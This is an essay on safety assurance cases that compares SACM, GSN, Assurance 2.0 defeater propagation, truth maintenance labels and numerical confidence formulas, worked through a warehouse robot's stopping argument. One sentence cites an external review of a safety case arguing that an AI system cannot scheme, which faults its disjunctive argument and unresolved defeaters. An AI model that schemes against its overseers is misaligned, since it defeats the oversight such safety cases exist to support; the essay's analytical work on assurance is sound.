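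In SACM 2.3, "assumed" and "defeated" are alternative values of the same property. When an assumption turns out to be false, changing its value to "defeated" erases the record that it was an assumption. OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel*, a change proposal for version 2.4, gives defeat a separate true-or-false flag, which an author can leave blank if nobody has decided.

The proposal also gives links a more exact meaning. For an ordinary inference, if the lower claim is undefeated, so is the upper one. For a counter-inference, if the lower claim is undefeated, the upper one is defeated. These rules are closer to something a computer could work out, but neither covers an ordinary inference whose lower claim has been defeated, which is the case the operator needs when P1 fails. They also contradict each other when a claim has both an undefeated argument for it and an undefeated argument against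 it. The proposal includes a field that records whether somebody decided on a defeat by opinion, by logic or by a stated rule. The default is opinion, so in practice SACM may leave the decision to users' judgement, as SCSC does.

OMG has also proposed a translation from GSN, in *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*. A GSN assumption becomes an assumed claim with an inference link to the goal it was attached to. This makes the assumption a premise of that goal, in agreement with Rushby's logical analysis. Software could then find "The floor is dry" among the premises of the top goal, but there would still be no link from that assumption to the stopping claim, which depends on it.

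### One argument or two?

The main argument and its confidence argument can stop matching, because a claim point holds only a reference to a goal or a section of a document. Suppose the warehouse operator raises the robot's speed limit from 2 to 2.5 m/s, and the developers adjust the governor and redo the proof. The claim point on the link to the proof keeps its name, and the confidence argument behind it still cites brake tests that all started from 2 m/s. Both arguments look complete, and neither diagram shows that they no longer match.

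In *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015) propose keeping confidence arguments and assurance arguments together. They give each argument strategy an element called a rationale, which is the root of a small confidence argument for that step alone. They keep each confidence argument local because reasons for trust depend on the setting. For example, a test method that works for one software module may be inadequate for another that runs several processes at once.

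In their example, tests of a module support the claim that a function works correctly. Three claims below the rationale answer the doubts that the testing process was unreliable, that the method was insufficient, and that other tests or operating staff had found errors nobody fixed. Their software can show the main argument, the confidence argument or both. One disadvantage is that a rationale doesn't show which kind of assertion is in question, whereas the position of a GSN claim point does.

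The two researchers tried this on an existing infusion pump assurance case with more than 600 elements and found 127 doubts. When they grouped the doubts afterwards, about half concerned inferences, 44% concerned premises and 6% concerned context, and these groups roughly match the three kinds of claim point. Only one doubt (0.8%) was about a premise that belonged in the confidence argument instead. This is weak evidence that Hawkins and colleagues exaggerated the problem of mixed arguments, because the pump case was a draft that covered confidence only briefly and so had little to mix in.

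The researchers resolved some doubts by changing the main argument, some by adding confidence claims and some by doing both. Premise P1 also shows how hard it is to separate the safety argument from the confidence argument. Weak brakes have a direct role in a collision, so under Hawkins and colleagues' rule P1 belongs in the safety argument. But P1 is also a reason why the proof is appropriate evidence, which would put it in the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues' pump example puts tampering by patients in the confidence argument, although tampering physically changes the pump. If the warehouse developers did the same with P1, someone who read only the safety argument would not learn that the proof depends on the brakes. It seems better to state a proof's physical premises as goals in the safety argument, and to leave questions such as whether the prover is reliable to the confidence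 argument.

Little evidence shows which arrangement works better. Hawkins and colleagues report clearer arguments and a smaller core, but only from "preliminary experience". Jarzębowicz and Wardziński tested their own method on one case. Neither group compared how well reviewers performed with each arrangement. Regulators may decide the choice for some developers, since the US Food and Drug Administration recommends a separate confidence argument for infusion pumps.

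The integrated form makes dependence easier to trace because a reviewer or a program can follow one connected structure from a doubt to the claims above it. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński concede that they still need efficient ways to keep the two kinds of argument consistent. Their layout would put the new speed limit and the old brake tests on the same screen, but somebody would still have to notice the mismatch.

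## How does doubt about one assumption spread through an argument?

GSN's working group leaves experts to judge how far a defeat spreads, whereas Assurance 2.0 has fixed rules that a program can apply. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International introduced the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They asked developers to write plain-language arguments that are nearly as rigorous as a logical deduction, and to search systematically for defeaters.

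### Blocks and sideclaims

An Assurance 2.0 case consists of argument blocks. Each block has a parent claim, the subclaims or evidence that support it, a written justification of the step and, usually, a sideclaim. The sideclaim states the conditions under which the step is sound. The whole block has this logical form:

sideclaim AND subclaim₁ AND … AND subclaimₙ IMPLIES parent claim

A sideclaim is therefore one more premise. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls the distinction between sideclaims and other premises "methodological rather than logical", and keeps it because the conditions on a step are often the main source of remaining doubt. For the warehouse robot, the sideclaim would be that stopping in time, with a brake command the planner can't cancel, is enough to avoid stationary obstacles.

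There were originally five kinds of block. Concretion makes a vague claim specific, substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or a proxy, decomposition splits a claim into parts, calculation derives one value from others, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby have since added a sixth, for a special kind of defeater described below.

Evidence enters the argument in two steps. A "measured" claim states what the evidence is, for example that tests covered a specified share of the code. A "useful" claim above it states what the evidence means, for example that the software contains no unreachable code. To judge the step between them, developers can ask how much more probable the evidence E would be if the useful claim C were true than if it were false. One measure of this is log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]. A large positive value supports the claim,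 a value near zero means the evidence is weak, and a large negative value counts against the claim.

### When is a case finished?

Developers must show that their argument is "indefeasibly sound", which *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains as meaning that "no credible new information would change the judgement". The argument must therefore meet two weaker conditions as well. It must be valid, with claims that connect without gaps from the leaves to the top, and sound, with a justification for every step that people find convincing. A program can check validity.

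The method's software treats each step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, prefer this to a tick box because whoever attaches a defeater can record why they object. A defeater that nobody has investigated is only a doubt. Developers investigate it by writing a separate argument, called a subcase, for or against it. If the subcase confirms the defeater, they have to change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a small residual risk. If it refutes the defeater, the original argument stands and the defeater can stay in the file as commentary.

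Defeaters of this sort are exploratory. An exact defeater, by contrast, directly negates the claim it points to and serves as a step in the main argument. Developers can use one to argue that a light works by refuting the claim that it is faulty, as in eliminative argumentation.

Indefeasibility is still a judgement, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may depend on hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect".

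### The propagation rules

Every claim has one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A program works them out from the bottom of the argument upwards.

| Part of the argument | Value |
|---|---|
| Assumption | true |
| Claim with nothing beneath it | unsupported |
| Measured claim | true if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Useful claim | true, unsupported or false, depending on whether the evidence is strongly for it, neutral or strongly against it; unsupported if the measured claim or sideclaim is not true |
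| Parent of an ordinary block | true if the sideclaim and all subclaims are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Parent of a disjunctive decomposition | true if the sideclaim and at least one subclaim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim under an exploratory defeater | unchanged if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim under an exact defeater | false if the defeater is true, true if it is false, unsupported if it is unsupported |

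An exploratory defeater can point to any node. If it points to evidence or to an argument step, it affects the claim directly above.

Under these rules, a false subclaim makes its parent unsupported rather than false. In each block, the parent is true if all the subclaims are true, but it may still be true if one of them is false. Concluding that the parent is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which is to infer "not A implies not B" from "A implies B". For example, at a braking rate of 2.9 m/s², premise P1 is false, but the robot still stops before the obstacle. A program that passed "false" upwards would wrongly report that the robot could not stop in time.

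An uninvestigated doubt and a confirmed defeater both make a claim unsupported, whatever support it had before. A confirmed defeater doesn't make the claim false, because it may not be the claim's exact opposite. For example, if someone confirms that "the brake tests used a different robot", the brakes may still be good. An uninvestigated doubt can't leave the claim true, because the method requires developers to resolve every doubt. Since the claim is unsupported in both cases, a reader has to look at the defeater to see what to do next. If the defeater is unsupported, somebody needs to investigate it. If it is true, the developers need to change the argument or the robot.

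As a result, a note that reads "I think there's something missing here" affects the top claim exactly as much as a report of failed brakes. Bloomfield and colleagues intend the rules only to show which parts of an unfinished case people still dispute, and they expect defeaters to be temporary. That aim is reasonable for developers, but the rules are less helpful to an operator who must decide whether to take a working robot out of service.

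Suppose a system is safe as long as either of two redundant subsystems, A and B, works. If the safety claim is split into the alternatives "A works" or "B works" (a disjunctive decomposition), the developers could argue only for A. But nobody knows in advance which subsystem will be working, and the two might interfere with each other. Bloomfield and colleagues would require the developers to prove safety in all three situations: both work, only A works, and only B works. They reserve disjunctive decomposition for templates that developers complete in different ways, and for arguments that support a defeater, where a single fault is enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which applies Assurance 2.0, lists a disjunctive argument among the safety case's faults, along with missing sideclaims and unresolved defeaters.

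### The light-bulb case

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with a light that an electrician has just installed. The top claim is that the light is OK, and its subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. A sideclaim is that nothing else needs considering. All of these are true at first, so the top claim is true.

A reviewer then attaches an exploratory defeater to the sideclaim, saying that the three subclaims are not enough because any of the parts might work now but soon fail. These possibilities form a disjunctive decomposition under the defeater, since one early failure would confirm it. The developers answer the possibility that the bulb will soon fail with an exact defeater, "Bulb has long life". They can support it by showing either that the bulb is an LED or that its label lists a life of 10,000 hours. They have evidence that it is an LED, but they don't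 develop the arguments about the switch and the wiring.

| Claim, from the bottom up | Value |
|---|---|
| The bulb is an LED | true |
| The bulb has a long life (exact defeater) | true |
| The bulb is OK now but wears out | false |
| The switch is OK now but soon fails | unsupported |
| The wiring is OK now but soon fails | unsupported |
| The three subclaims are not enough (exploratory defeater) | unsupported |
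| Nothing else needs considering (sideclaim) | unsupported |
| The light is OK | unsupported |

The developers have dealt with the bulb, but the top claim still lacks support. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that future failure is a valid concern. They would rewrite the main argument so that "OK" means working now and for a specified time, and then mark the defeater as addressed.

If the developers instead refuted the doubts about the switch and wiring, all three possibilities would be false. But the parent of a disjunctive decomposition can only be true or unsupported, so the exploratory defeater would stay unsupported and still block the top claim. The same problem affects a smaller version of the example, in which the exact defeater is "the light is faulty" and the developers refute every reason it might be. Taken literally, the rules never make that defeater false, so they never make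 "the light is OK" true.

Passing "false" upwards would again commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because refuting three faults does not rule out a fourth. The step is safe if the list of faults is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this exception, but their software does not interpret the wording of claims and so can't detect it. They advise authors to use another exact defeater. For example, the developers could attach "The light will last" directly to the exploratory defeater and support it with positive claims about all three parts.

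### The rules as a program

Bloomfield and colleagues also translate the rules into answer set programming, in which a solver works out what follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. Three of the rules, with shortened names, are:

```
parent :- subclaims, sideclaim, -defeater.
claim  :- -exact_defeater.
-claim :- exact_defeater.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and a minus sign means that the statement is false. The solver may prove a claim, prove its negation or prove neither, in which case the claim is unsupported. Under the first rule, an uninvestigated doubt blocks a claim because the solver must prove that the defeater is false, and it cannot do so without a subcase. If nobody has attached a defeater, the translation omits that condition.

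The software, Clarissa/ASCE, extends an assurance case editor by the British company Adelard. In their May 2024 report, Bloomfield and colleagues noted that it did not yet support refutational reasoning, which assesses claims as false. That August, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) described a plug-in that exports a whole case to a solver called s(CASP), and demonstrated it on a case for ArduCopter, an open-source drone. The exported rules for claims and evidence include the condition that a defeater is false. If the solver can't prove the top claim, the user can run the negated query to list the unresolved defeaters.

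The plug-in therefore covers ordinary blocks and exploratory defeaters. Exact defeaters and counter-evidence both require rules that can conclude a claim is false, and the rules that Murugesan and colleagues print for claims and evidence never do. Bloomfield and Rushby's project page, *Assurance 2.0*, lists tools for logical assessment, defeaters and residual doubts, but does not mention refutational reasoning. Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3* describes how users of the commercial editor can add defeaters, answer them, mark them as addressed and hide them, but does not describe any propagation of values. The rules for "false" may not have been implemented in any tool yet.

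### One calibration, two premises

The propagation rules show whether a claim has lost its support. To see which assumptions it rests on, a program can also attach a set of assumptions to each claim. The set for an assumption contains only that assumption, evidence adds nothing, and a parent's set is the union of the sets beneath it:

A(parent) = A(sideclaim) ∪ A(subclaim₁) ∪ … ∪ A(subclaimₙ)

Suppose the warehouse robot uses one sensor to measure both its distance from obstacles and its speed. The bound on range error (P3) and the bound on speed (P4) then both depend on assumption K, that the sensor is accurately calibrated.

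| Claim | Support | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| P1, braking | brake tests, if the floor is dry | {dry floor} |
| P2, delay | timing tests, if the clock is accurate | {clock} |
| P3, range error | K | {K} |
| P4, speed | K | {K} |
| P5, aisle width | the floor plan, if it is current | {floor plan} |
| The governor stops the robot in time | the proof, with the sideclaim that P1 to P5 hold | {dry floor, clock, K, floor plan} |
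| The planner cannot cancel the brake command | an inspection, if the wiring is unchanged | {wiring} |
| The robot does not hit stationary obstacles | the two claims above, with the sideclaim that they are enough | {dry floor, clock, K, floor plan, wiring, enough} |

If a technician doubts the calibration, K becomes unsupported, then P3 and P4, then the stopping claim and finally the top claim. K appears only once in the top claim's set, but the doubt reaches the top claim by two routes, one through P3 and one through P4. Developers who respond by measuring the range error independently will block only one of them.

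The shared assumption also matters physically, because two faults together can cause a collision that neither would cause alone. Suppose bad calibration lets the range error reach 0.225 m while the robot travels at 2.03 m/s, with the other premises at their limits. The larger range error alone would leave 0.875 m for a robot that needs 0.867 m to stop. The higher speed alone would raise the stopping distance to 0.890 m, with 0.9 m available. With both faults, the robot has 0.875 m but needs 0.890 m, so it hits the obstacle. Under the three-valued rules, the top claim is unsupported in all three cases, because one unsupported premise is enough.

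Suppose that K is sound, but a surveyor challenges P5, the premise about aisle width that the proof never uses. P5 and every claim above it become unsupported, although the robot is as safe as before. This happens because the program follows only the connections that the developers recorded, so it traces argument dependence rather than truth dependence.

The overhanging pallet causes the opposite error. If the developers assume that the two subclaims are enough to support the top claim, the program marks that assumption true. If there are no open doubts elsewhere, it also marks the top claim true, even if a load sticks out 30 cm ahead of the sensor. The set still lists the assumption that the subclaims are enough, so a reviewer can ask about pallets.

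### Alternative sets of assumptions

A union of sets includes every assumption that an argument uses, even those that have backups. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a way to represent backups. A truth maintenance system, or TMS, is a program that records inferences so that it can revise conclusions when assumptions change. De Kleer wanted one that could compare several possibilities at once. To troubleshoot an electronic circuit, for instance, it would start from the assumption that each component works and use contradictory predictions to narrow down which one had failed.

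De Kleer's program gives each conclusion a label, which is a list of sets of assumptions, each enough to derive the conclusion by itself. The program discards any set that contains a smaller sufficient set, and any set whose members contradict one another.

The robot's developers could use such labels to see whether a backup helps. Suppose they add tape-measure checks as another way to establish P3, assuming the tape is accurate. They might also add a wheel sensor as another way to establish P4, assuming the wheels do not slip.

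| Support on record | Label for "P3 and P4 both hold" |
|---|---|
| sensor only | {K} |
| sensor, with tape checks for P3 | {K} |
| sensor, with tape checks for P3 and a wheel sensor for P4 | {K}, {tape, no slip} |

The tape checks don't help on their own, because P4 still needs K. The combined set {K, tape} contains {K}, so the program discards it. Once the wheel sensor is in place, both premises can still be supported even if the calibration is bad. A union would list K, the tape and the wheels together, so a reader could not tell that K had become replaceable. Similarly, under the ordinary Assurance 2.0 rule, if the developers treated the two ways of establishing P3 as ordinary subclaims, a doubt about K would leave P3 unsupported despite the tape checks.

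Labels could also deal with P5. If somebody proved the theorem again without P5 and recorded both proofs, the new proof would have the same assumptions except the floor plan, and the program would keep this smaller set and discard the larger one. This works only once the new proof is recorded, because de Kleer defines a label relative to the inferences the program has received. Labels therefore trace argument dependence too. Maintaining them may also take a lot of computation, since n assumptions allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 assumptions.

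No assurance case tool appears to use labels of this kind. The closest proposal is in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013). Rushby mentions truth maintenance but considers special logics for revisable reasoning unnecessary for assurance cases. He instead adds a switch d to each premise p in a theorem prover, so that the premise becomes "if not d, then p". A reviewer who doubts the premise turns d on and checks whether the proof still succeeds.

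In Rushby's example, two lines of argument support the claim that a control system can handle two hazards at once. One cites how the developers built its two protection systems, and the other cites experience with a similar system. With both doubts switched on, the prover can no longer show that the system is safe. Rushby then adds only the assumption that the two doubts are not both true, and the proof succeeds again. A reviewer can learn this way that either line of argument is enough, but must think to try that combination. De Kleer's program would list both alternatives automatically.

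### Should doubt also travel downwards?

The rules spread doubt up an argument but not down. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, without saying who holds it, the view that doubt should spread down too. Suppose the robot's developers turn "the robot does not hit things" into the more specific claim "the robot does not hit stationary obstacles". If a reviewer challenges that step, everything below it may be supporting the wrong claim, but the rules leave the lower claims unchanged.

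Bloomfield and colleagues reply that no calculation can determine which parts of a challenged argument need to change, so any rule would be open to dispute. They think upward propagation is enough to test validity and direct attention to the most likely problems. Their choice seems right for truth values. The stopping theorem is still true even though forklifts move, and calling it unsupported would treat a claim that may be irrelevant as one that may be false. A tool could mark relevance separately and let that mark spread downwards.

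### Should "false" travel upwards?

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, most of whom work at the Norwegian industrial certification company DNV, proposed a different rule for ordinary steps in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (European Safety and Reliability Conference, 2025). They argue that subclaims and sideclaims should affect a parent claim differently. If the sideclaim is true, the parent takes the combined value of its subclaims, even when that value is false. Otherwise the parent is "uncertain", their word for unsupported.

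| Subclaims | Sideclaim | Parent in Assurance 2.0 | Parent in the ESREL proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| false | true | unsupported | false |
| unsupported | true | unsupported | uncertain |
| any value | false or unsupported | unsupported | uncertain |

One example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that it detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The proxy evidence is that the tool found as many cracks as experts did in the same test images. The sideclaim is that experts perform about as well on images as they do in person. A defeater to the sideclaim is that experts might find more cracks in person. That doubt is unresolved, so the top claim is uncertain, and Assurance 2.0 would also treat it as unsupported.

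If the tool had done worse on the images than the experts and the sideclaim were true, the top claim would be false under the ESREL proposal but unsupported under Assurance 2.0. "False" seems the better answer, because if the images are a fair proxy, a tool that does worse on them also does worse than an inspector. But the ESREL rule gives the wrong answer for a robot that brakes at 2.9 m/s². If P1 is one of the subclaims, the rule would make the stopping claim false because P1 is false, although the robot still stops in time.

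The two situations differ in whether the parent claim could be true without its subclaims. The robot can stop in time without meeting P1, so the parent should not be marked false just because P1 is. The light, however, can't be faulty unless it has at least one of the faults on a complete list of possible faults. Refuting every item on that list should therefore refute the claim that the light is faulty, as the ESREL rule would allow. Authors could get the right result in both situations by stating in each sideclaim whether the subclaims are necessary as well as sufficient.

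Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases. Their ESREL proposal sets a stricter condition for assumptions than Assurance 2.0, which treats an assumption as true once its author has justified it. Under the proposal, when knowledge about a claim is weak, developers may assume it only if somebody can reliably enforce it, or can detect when it fails and respond. For example, they could assume the robot stays calibrated if an automatic check stopped it whenever the sensor drifted. To assume the floor is dry, they would first need somebody to take responsibility for watching the roof.

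## Can confidence in a claim be calculated from confidence in its assumptions?

A three-valued argument treats an assumption as simply true, so an engineer who is only 90% sure that the warehouse floor stays dry can't record her uncertainty. Numerical methods let her give each assumption a probability and calculate a probability for the claims above it. Bloomfield and Rushby published one such method in December 2025. They define confidence in a claim as an assessor's subjective estimate of the probability that it is true, and doubt as one minus confidence.

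The calculation starts only after the argument has passed the logical checks and the developers have resolved its defeaters. The result can help them decide where more evidence is worth its cost, or how far to relax the standard of evidence for a less critical item. The Baconian counts of eliminative argumentation would not serve this purpose because they are ranks, and adding or multiplying ranks is not meaningful, as Graydon explains in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016).

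### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method had two rules. For a parent claim whose n subclaims have confidence c₁ to cₙ and doubts d₁ to dₙ, they are:

- product: confidence in the parent is at least c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ
- sum of doubts: doubt about the parent is at most d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, or 1 if the sum is larger

Unlike the sum of doubts, the product rule requires the subclaims to be independent. If the developers have 95% confidence in each of the stopping theorem's five premises, the product rule gives 77% and the sum of doubts gives 75%. With 20 such premises, the results are 36% and 0%.

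Both rules concern the probability that all the subclaims are true. The parent claim may be true even if a subclaim is false, so the results are lower bounds on the probability that the parent is true. For example, the stopping claim is still true if the brakes deliver 2.9 m/s².

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Calculated confidence falls at every level, so a large case always ends with a low number, and how the argument is organised makes little difference. They trace the problem to the logical reading of an argument, which joins all the subclaims with AND. Developers may add a subclaim to cover a different situation, or to give a second reason to believe the same thing. A second reason ought to raise confidence, but under both rules it lowers the calculated value.

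### Four ways to combine subclaims

In the newer method, assessors consider all the scenarios in which the parent claim would be false and estimate how much of the doubt from these scenarios each subclaim eliminates. The formula depends on how much the scenarios that different subclaims eliminate overlap.

| How the subclaims are related | Confidence in the parent, before the sideclaim | Result for subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80% |
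|---|---|---|
| Diverse: each is an independent reason to believe the parent | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ | 99.7% |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate set of situations | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ, where each weight w is a share of the total risk | 86.5%, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Contained: one covers everything that the others cover | the largest of c₁ to cₙ | 90% |
| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before it | c₁ × (c₂ if the first is true) × (c₃ if the first two are true) | 76.1%, with conditional values of 89% and 95% |

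The old rules would give 61% and 55% for the same three subclaims. The result can therefore range from 55% to 99.7% with the same inputs, and the assessors' judgement of how the subclaims are related may matter more than the confidence they assign to each one.

Assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of diverse subclaims, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. The product of the doubts, 5% and 10%, is 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. But if assessors are only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the two methods are adequately diverse, the result falls to about 89.5%.

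That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though adding the static analysis has not made the tests any worse. The multiplication leaves out the possibility that the parent is true even if the sideclaim is false. If the two methods overlapped completely, the formula for contained subclaims would still give 95%. Allowing for that possibility gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The 89.5% figure is a safe lower bound, but it is misleading when judging whether the static analysis was worth doing.

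For partitioned subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both at once. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average weighted by share of risk is 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence that the division is complete gives 89.6%.

The cumulative formula suits a sequence in which every step must succeed. Barrett and colleagues, in their study of frontier AI, give the example of detecting a new cyberattack, revising the safety case and withdrawing the AI system. The formula for contained subclaims is mainly useful as a cautious substitute for the diverse one. Two subclaims at 49% give 74% if they are independent, 49% if they overlap completely and 98% if they don't overlap at all.

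### Applying the formulas to a proof

Suppose the robot's developers have 99.9% confidence in the stopping proof and 90% confidence in the sideclaim that its premises hold. Confidence in the stopping claim is then 0.999 × 0.9, or 89.9%. A flawless proof would raise it only to 90%, but raising confidence in the premises to 95% would raise it to 94.9%. Because the confidences are multiplied and none is above 100%, the argument can't provide more confidence than the developers have in its weakest assumption.

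Confidence that all the premises hold can be well below confidence in any one of them. If the five premises are independent and the developers have 98% confidence in each, confidence that all five hold is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Removing P5, the premise about aisle width, which the proof never uses, raises the figure to 92% without any change to the robot or the warehouse.

Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula, based on guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for the effect of a mistaken argument on risk:

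R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the robot would have one collision per million hours if the argument is right and one per thousand hours if it is wrong. With 90% confidence, the overall risk is about one collision per 10,000 hours. More than 99% of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so lowering R₁ would barely help. The developers would do better to check the premises or to make the robot less dangerous if the premises are false, for example by adding a soft bumper.

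### Twelve techniques and their counterexamples

In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 earlier methods. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods. For the other three, they had no worked example that they could reproduce and vary.

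One counterexample, from Graydon and Holloway, concerns a method by Zhao and colleagues. In the original example, confidence that two hazards have been eliminated is 90%, confidence that the hazard list is complete is 85%, and the calculated confidence that the system is safe is 89.46%. Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the hazard list to 0.1%, and confidence in safety fell only to 86.40%. That result seems unreasonable for someone who has almost no confidence in the hazard list. The cause is a table of probabilities that Zhao and colleagues themselves call "very arbitrary". Even if the list is incomplete, the table sets the probability that the premises are adequate to at least 80%, so distrust in the list alone cannot lower confidence in safety below 72%.

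Other counterexamples show that strong evidence about some hazards can hide weak evidence about another. In one, a system has 21 hazards, and formal verification supports the claim that 20 of them have been eliminated. For one of these 20, somebody entered the premises incorrectly into the theorem prover, so the proof doesn't show that the hazard has been eliminated. The assessors cut the rating of that evidence from 0.8 to 0.05. The rating of the top claim falls only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the argument is still acceptable under the method.

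Results can also depend on how developers divide up the hazards. In Graydon and Holloway's example, strong evidence shows that nine hazards are under control, but the responsible engineer thinks the tenth probably is not. On a scale from −2 to 2, a weighted-average method rates the safety claim at 1.85. If the developers describe the first nine hazards as one, the rating falls to 1.25, although the system and the evidence are the same. Bloomfield and Rushby restate the objection in percentages. Subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

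### Which objections survive?

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the hazard-list example by treating completeness of the list as a sideclaim and multiplying the confidences. Confidence in safety is then 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, in the original example and 0.09% in the pessimistic one. (They quote the pessimistic input as 0.01%, which would give 0.009%.) They add that the pessimistic calculation would never take place, because a sideclaim with so little confidence would fail the logical assessment. This reply works as long as readers treat 0.09% as the amount of support the argument gives, not as the chance that the system is safe.

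Bloomfield and Rushby answer the 21-hazard example in the same way. They argue that nobody would judge a claim true if its proof used the wrong premises, so the developers would have to repair the argument before calculating confidence. This deals with faults that somebody has noticed, but the logical assessment catches them, not the calculation, and the average could still hide a weakness mild enough to pass that assessment. With 19 equally weighted subclaims at 95% and one at 70%, the average is 93.75%. They expect assessors to be able to use the numbers to find claims that are only weakly true, which will work if assessors read the figure for every subclaim and not just the one at the top.

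Their reply to the splitting example is less convincing. They call the example contrived because arguments usually divide naturally and smaller subclaims would have lower confidence. If developers divided one test campaign into ten, each part would provide less confidence than the whole. That may be true of tests, but dividing one hazard into ten more specific ones needn't make anyone less sure that each is under control. Confidence in each of the ten would have to drop from 95% to about 75% to keep the average at 72.5%.

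The weights in their own formula provide a better answer. If the original subclaim covered half the risk, each of the ten parts covers a twentieth, and the weighted average remains 72.5%. The objection applies to equal weights but not to weights based on risk. People do make the mistake of using equal weights. Graydon and Holloway found them in all the published examples that gave weights for an argument over hazards.

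An average may also measure confidence in the wrong claim. Suppose a system has 20 hazards, and its developers are 95% confident that each is under control. They can then be 95% confident that the system will cope with whichever hazard arises next. But safety cases more often claim that all the identified hazards are under control. If the 20 subclaims are independent, confidence in that claim is only 36%, the product that Bloomfield and Rushby found too pessimistic. They recommend the partitioned formula for arguments over hazards, but assessors should first check which of the two claims the case makes.

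The objection about missing evidence is also valid. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for the input probabilities, and few of the methods specified how much confidence is enough to put a system into service. Only two of the 12 had been tested on people. In one test, by Cyra and Górski, 31 master's students judged small arguments. The method's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' answers differed when they judged the same argument twice. But Cyra and Górski had used the students' answers to set the method's parameters, so agreement was to be expected. In the other test, 21 experts watched a presentation and gave their opinions in a survey.

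Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, whether acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no such tests of their new method. They offer it as a supplement to logical assessment, and it may well be useful for comparing arguments or finding weak points. Nobody has shown that a figure such as 89.9% is accurate enough to use in deciding whether a robot should operate.

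### Shared assumptions

The formulas can give the wrong answer when subclaims share an assumption. Suppose the only doubt about P3 (range error) and P4 (speed) is assumption K, that the robot's sensor is accurately calibrated, and the developers are 90% confident in K. The product rule gives 81% confidence that both premises hold. The correct figure is 90%, because both premises are true if K is true and false otherwise.

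Overstating confidence is more dangerous than understating it. Suppose two sets of brake tests support P1, the braking premise, and both used this sensor to measure speed. If K is again the only doubt, each set alone gives 90% confidence. The formula for diverse subclaims gives 99%, but the correct figure is still 90%, because one bad calibration would invalidate both sets. Treating a shared assumption as two independent ones understates confidence when the parent needs both subclaims and overstates it when either would be enough.

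A Bayesian network can represent a shared assumption directly. Each node in the network is an uncertain statement, and an arrow shows that one statement affects the probability of another. Tables give the probability of each statement for every combination of the statements that affect it. For the robot, K would be one node with arrows to P3 and P4. Suppose each premise has a 99% chance of holding if the calibration is good and a 50% chance if it is bad. Confidence is then 94% in each premise and 91% in both together, compared with 89% from multiplying.

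In the network, evidence against one claim can also lower confidence in another. If a technician finds that the range error exceeds its limit, confidence in K falls from 90% to 15%, and confidence in P4 falls from 94% to 57%, although nobody has checked the speed. The three-valued rules would have left P4 unchanged.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply a network to software testing, where the shared assumption is that the specification is correct. A mistake in the specification can make the software wrong and also spoil the test oracle, which is used to decide whether each test result is right, so the faulty software may pass. They report that accepting only specifications that are easy to test cuts the chance of faulty software passing from 33% to 13%. The probabilities they print give about 14% and 8% instead, which is still a reduction. They say that they invented the inputs.

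They recommend networks only for steps whose subclaims have complicated dependencies, because somebody has to build each network by hand. Ordinary arguments don't show which subclaims share a cause, so software that converts them into networks automatically will leave out the arrows for shared causes. The sets of assumptions from the three-valued method could be a starting point for finding these causes. K appears in the sets for both P3 and P4, so assessors would at least know not to treat those premises as independent.

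### Ignorance

A Bayesian network needs a probability for K even if nobody has examined the sensor. An assessor might choose 50%, but she might choose the same figure if half of a thousand calibration checks had failed. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these situations by letting assessors leave part of their belief uncommitted. They divide a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "either". The share for "true" is the belief in the claim, and one minus the share for "false" is its plausibility. With no evidence, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1.

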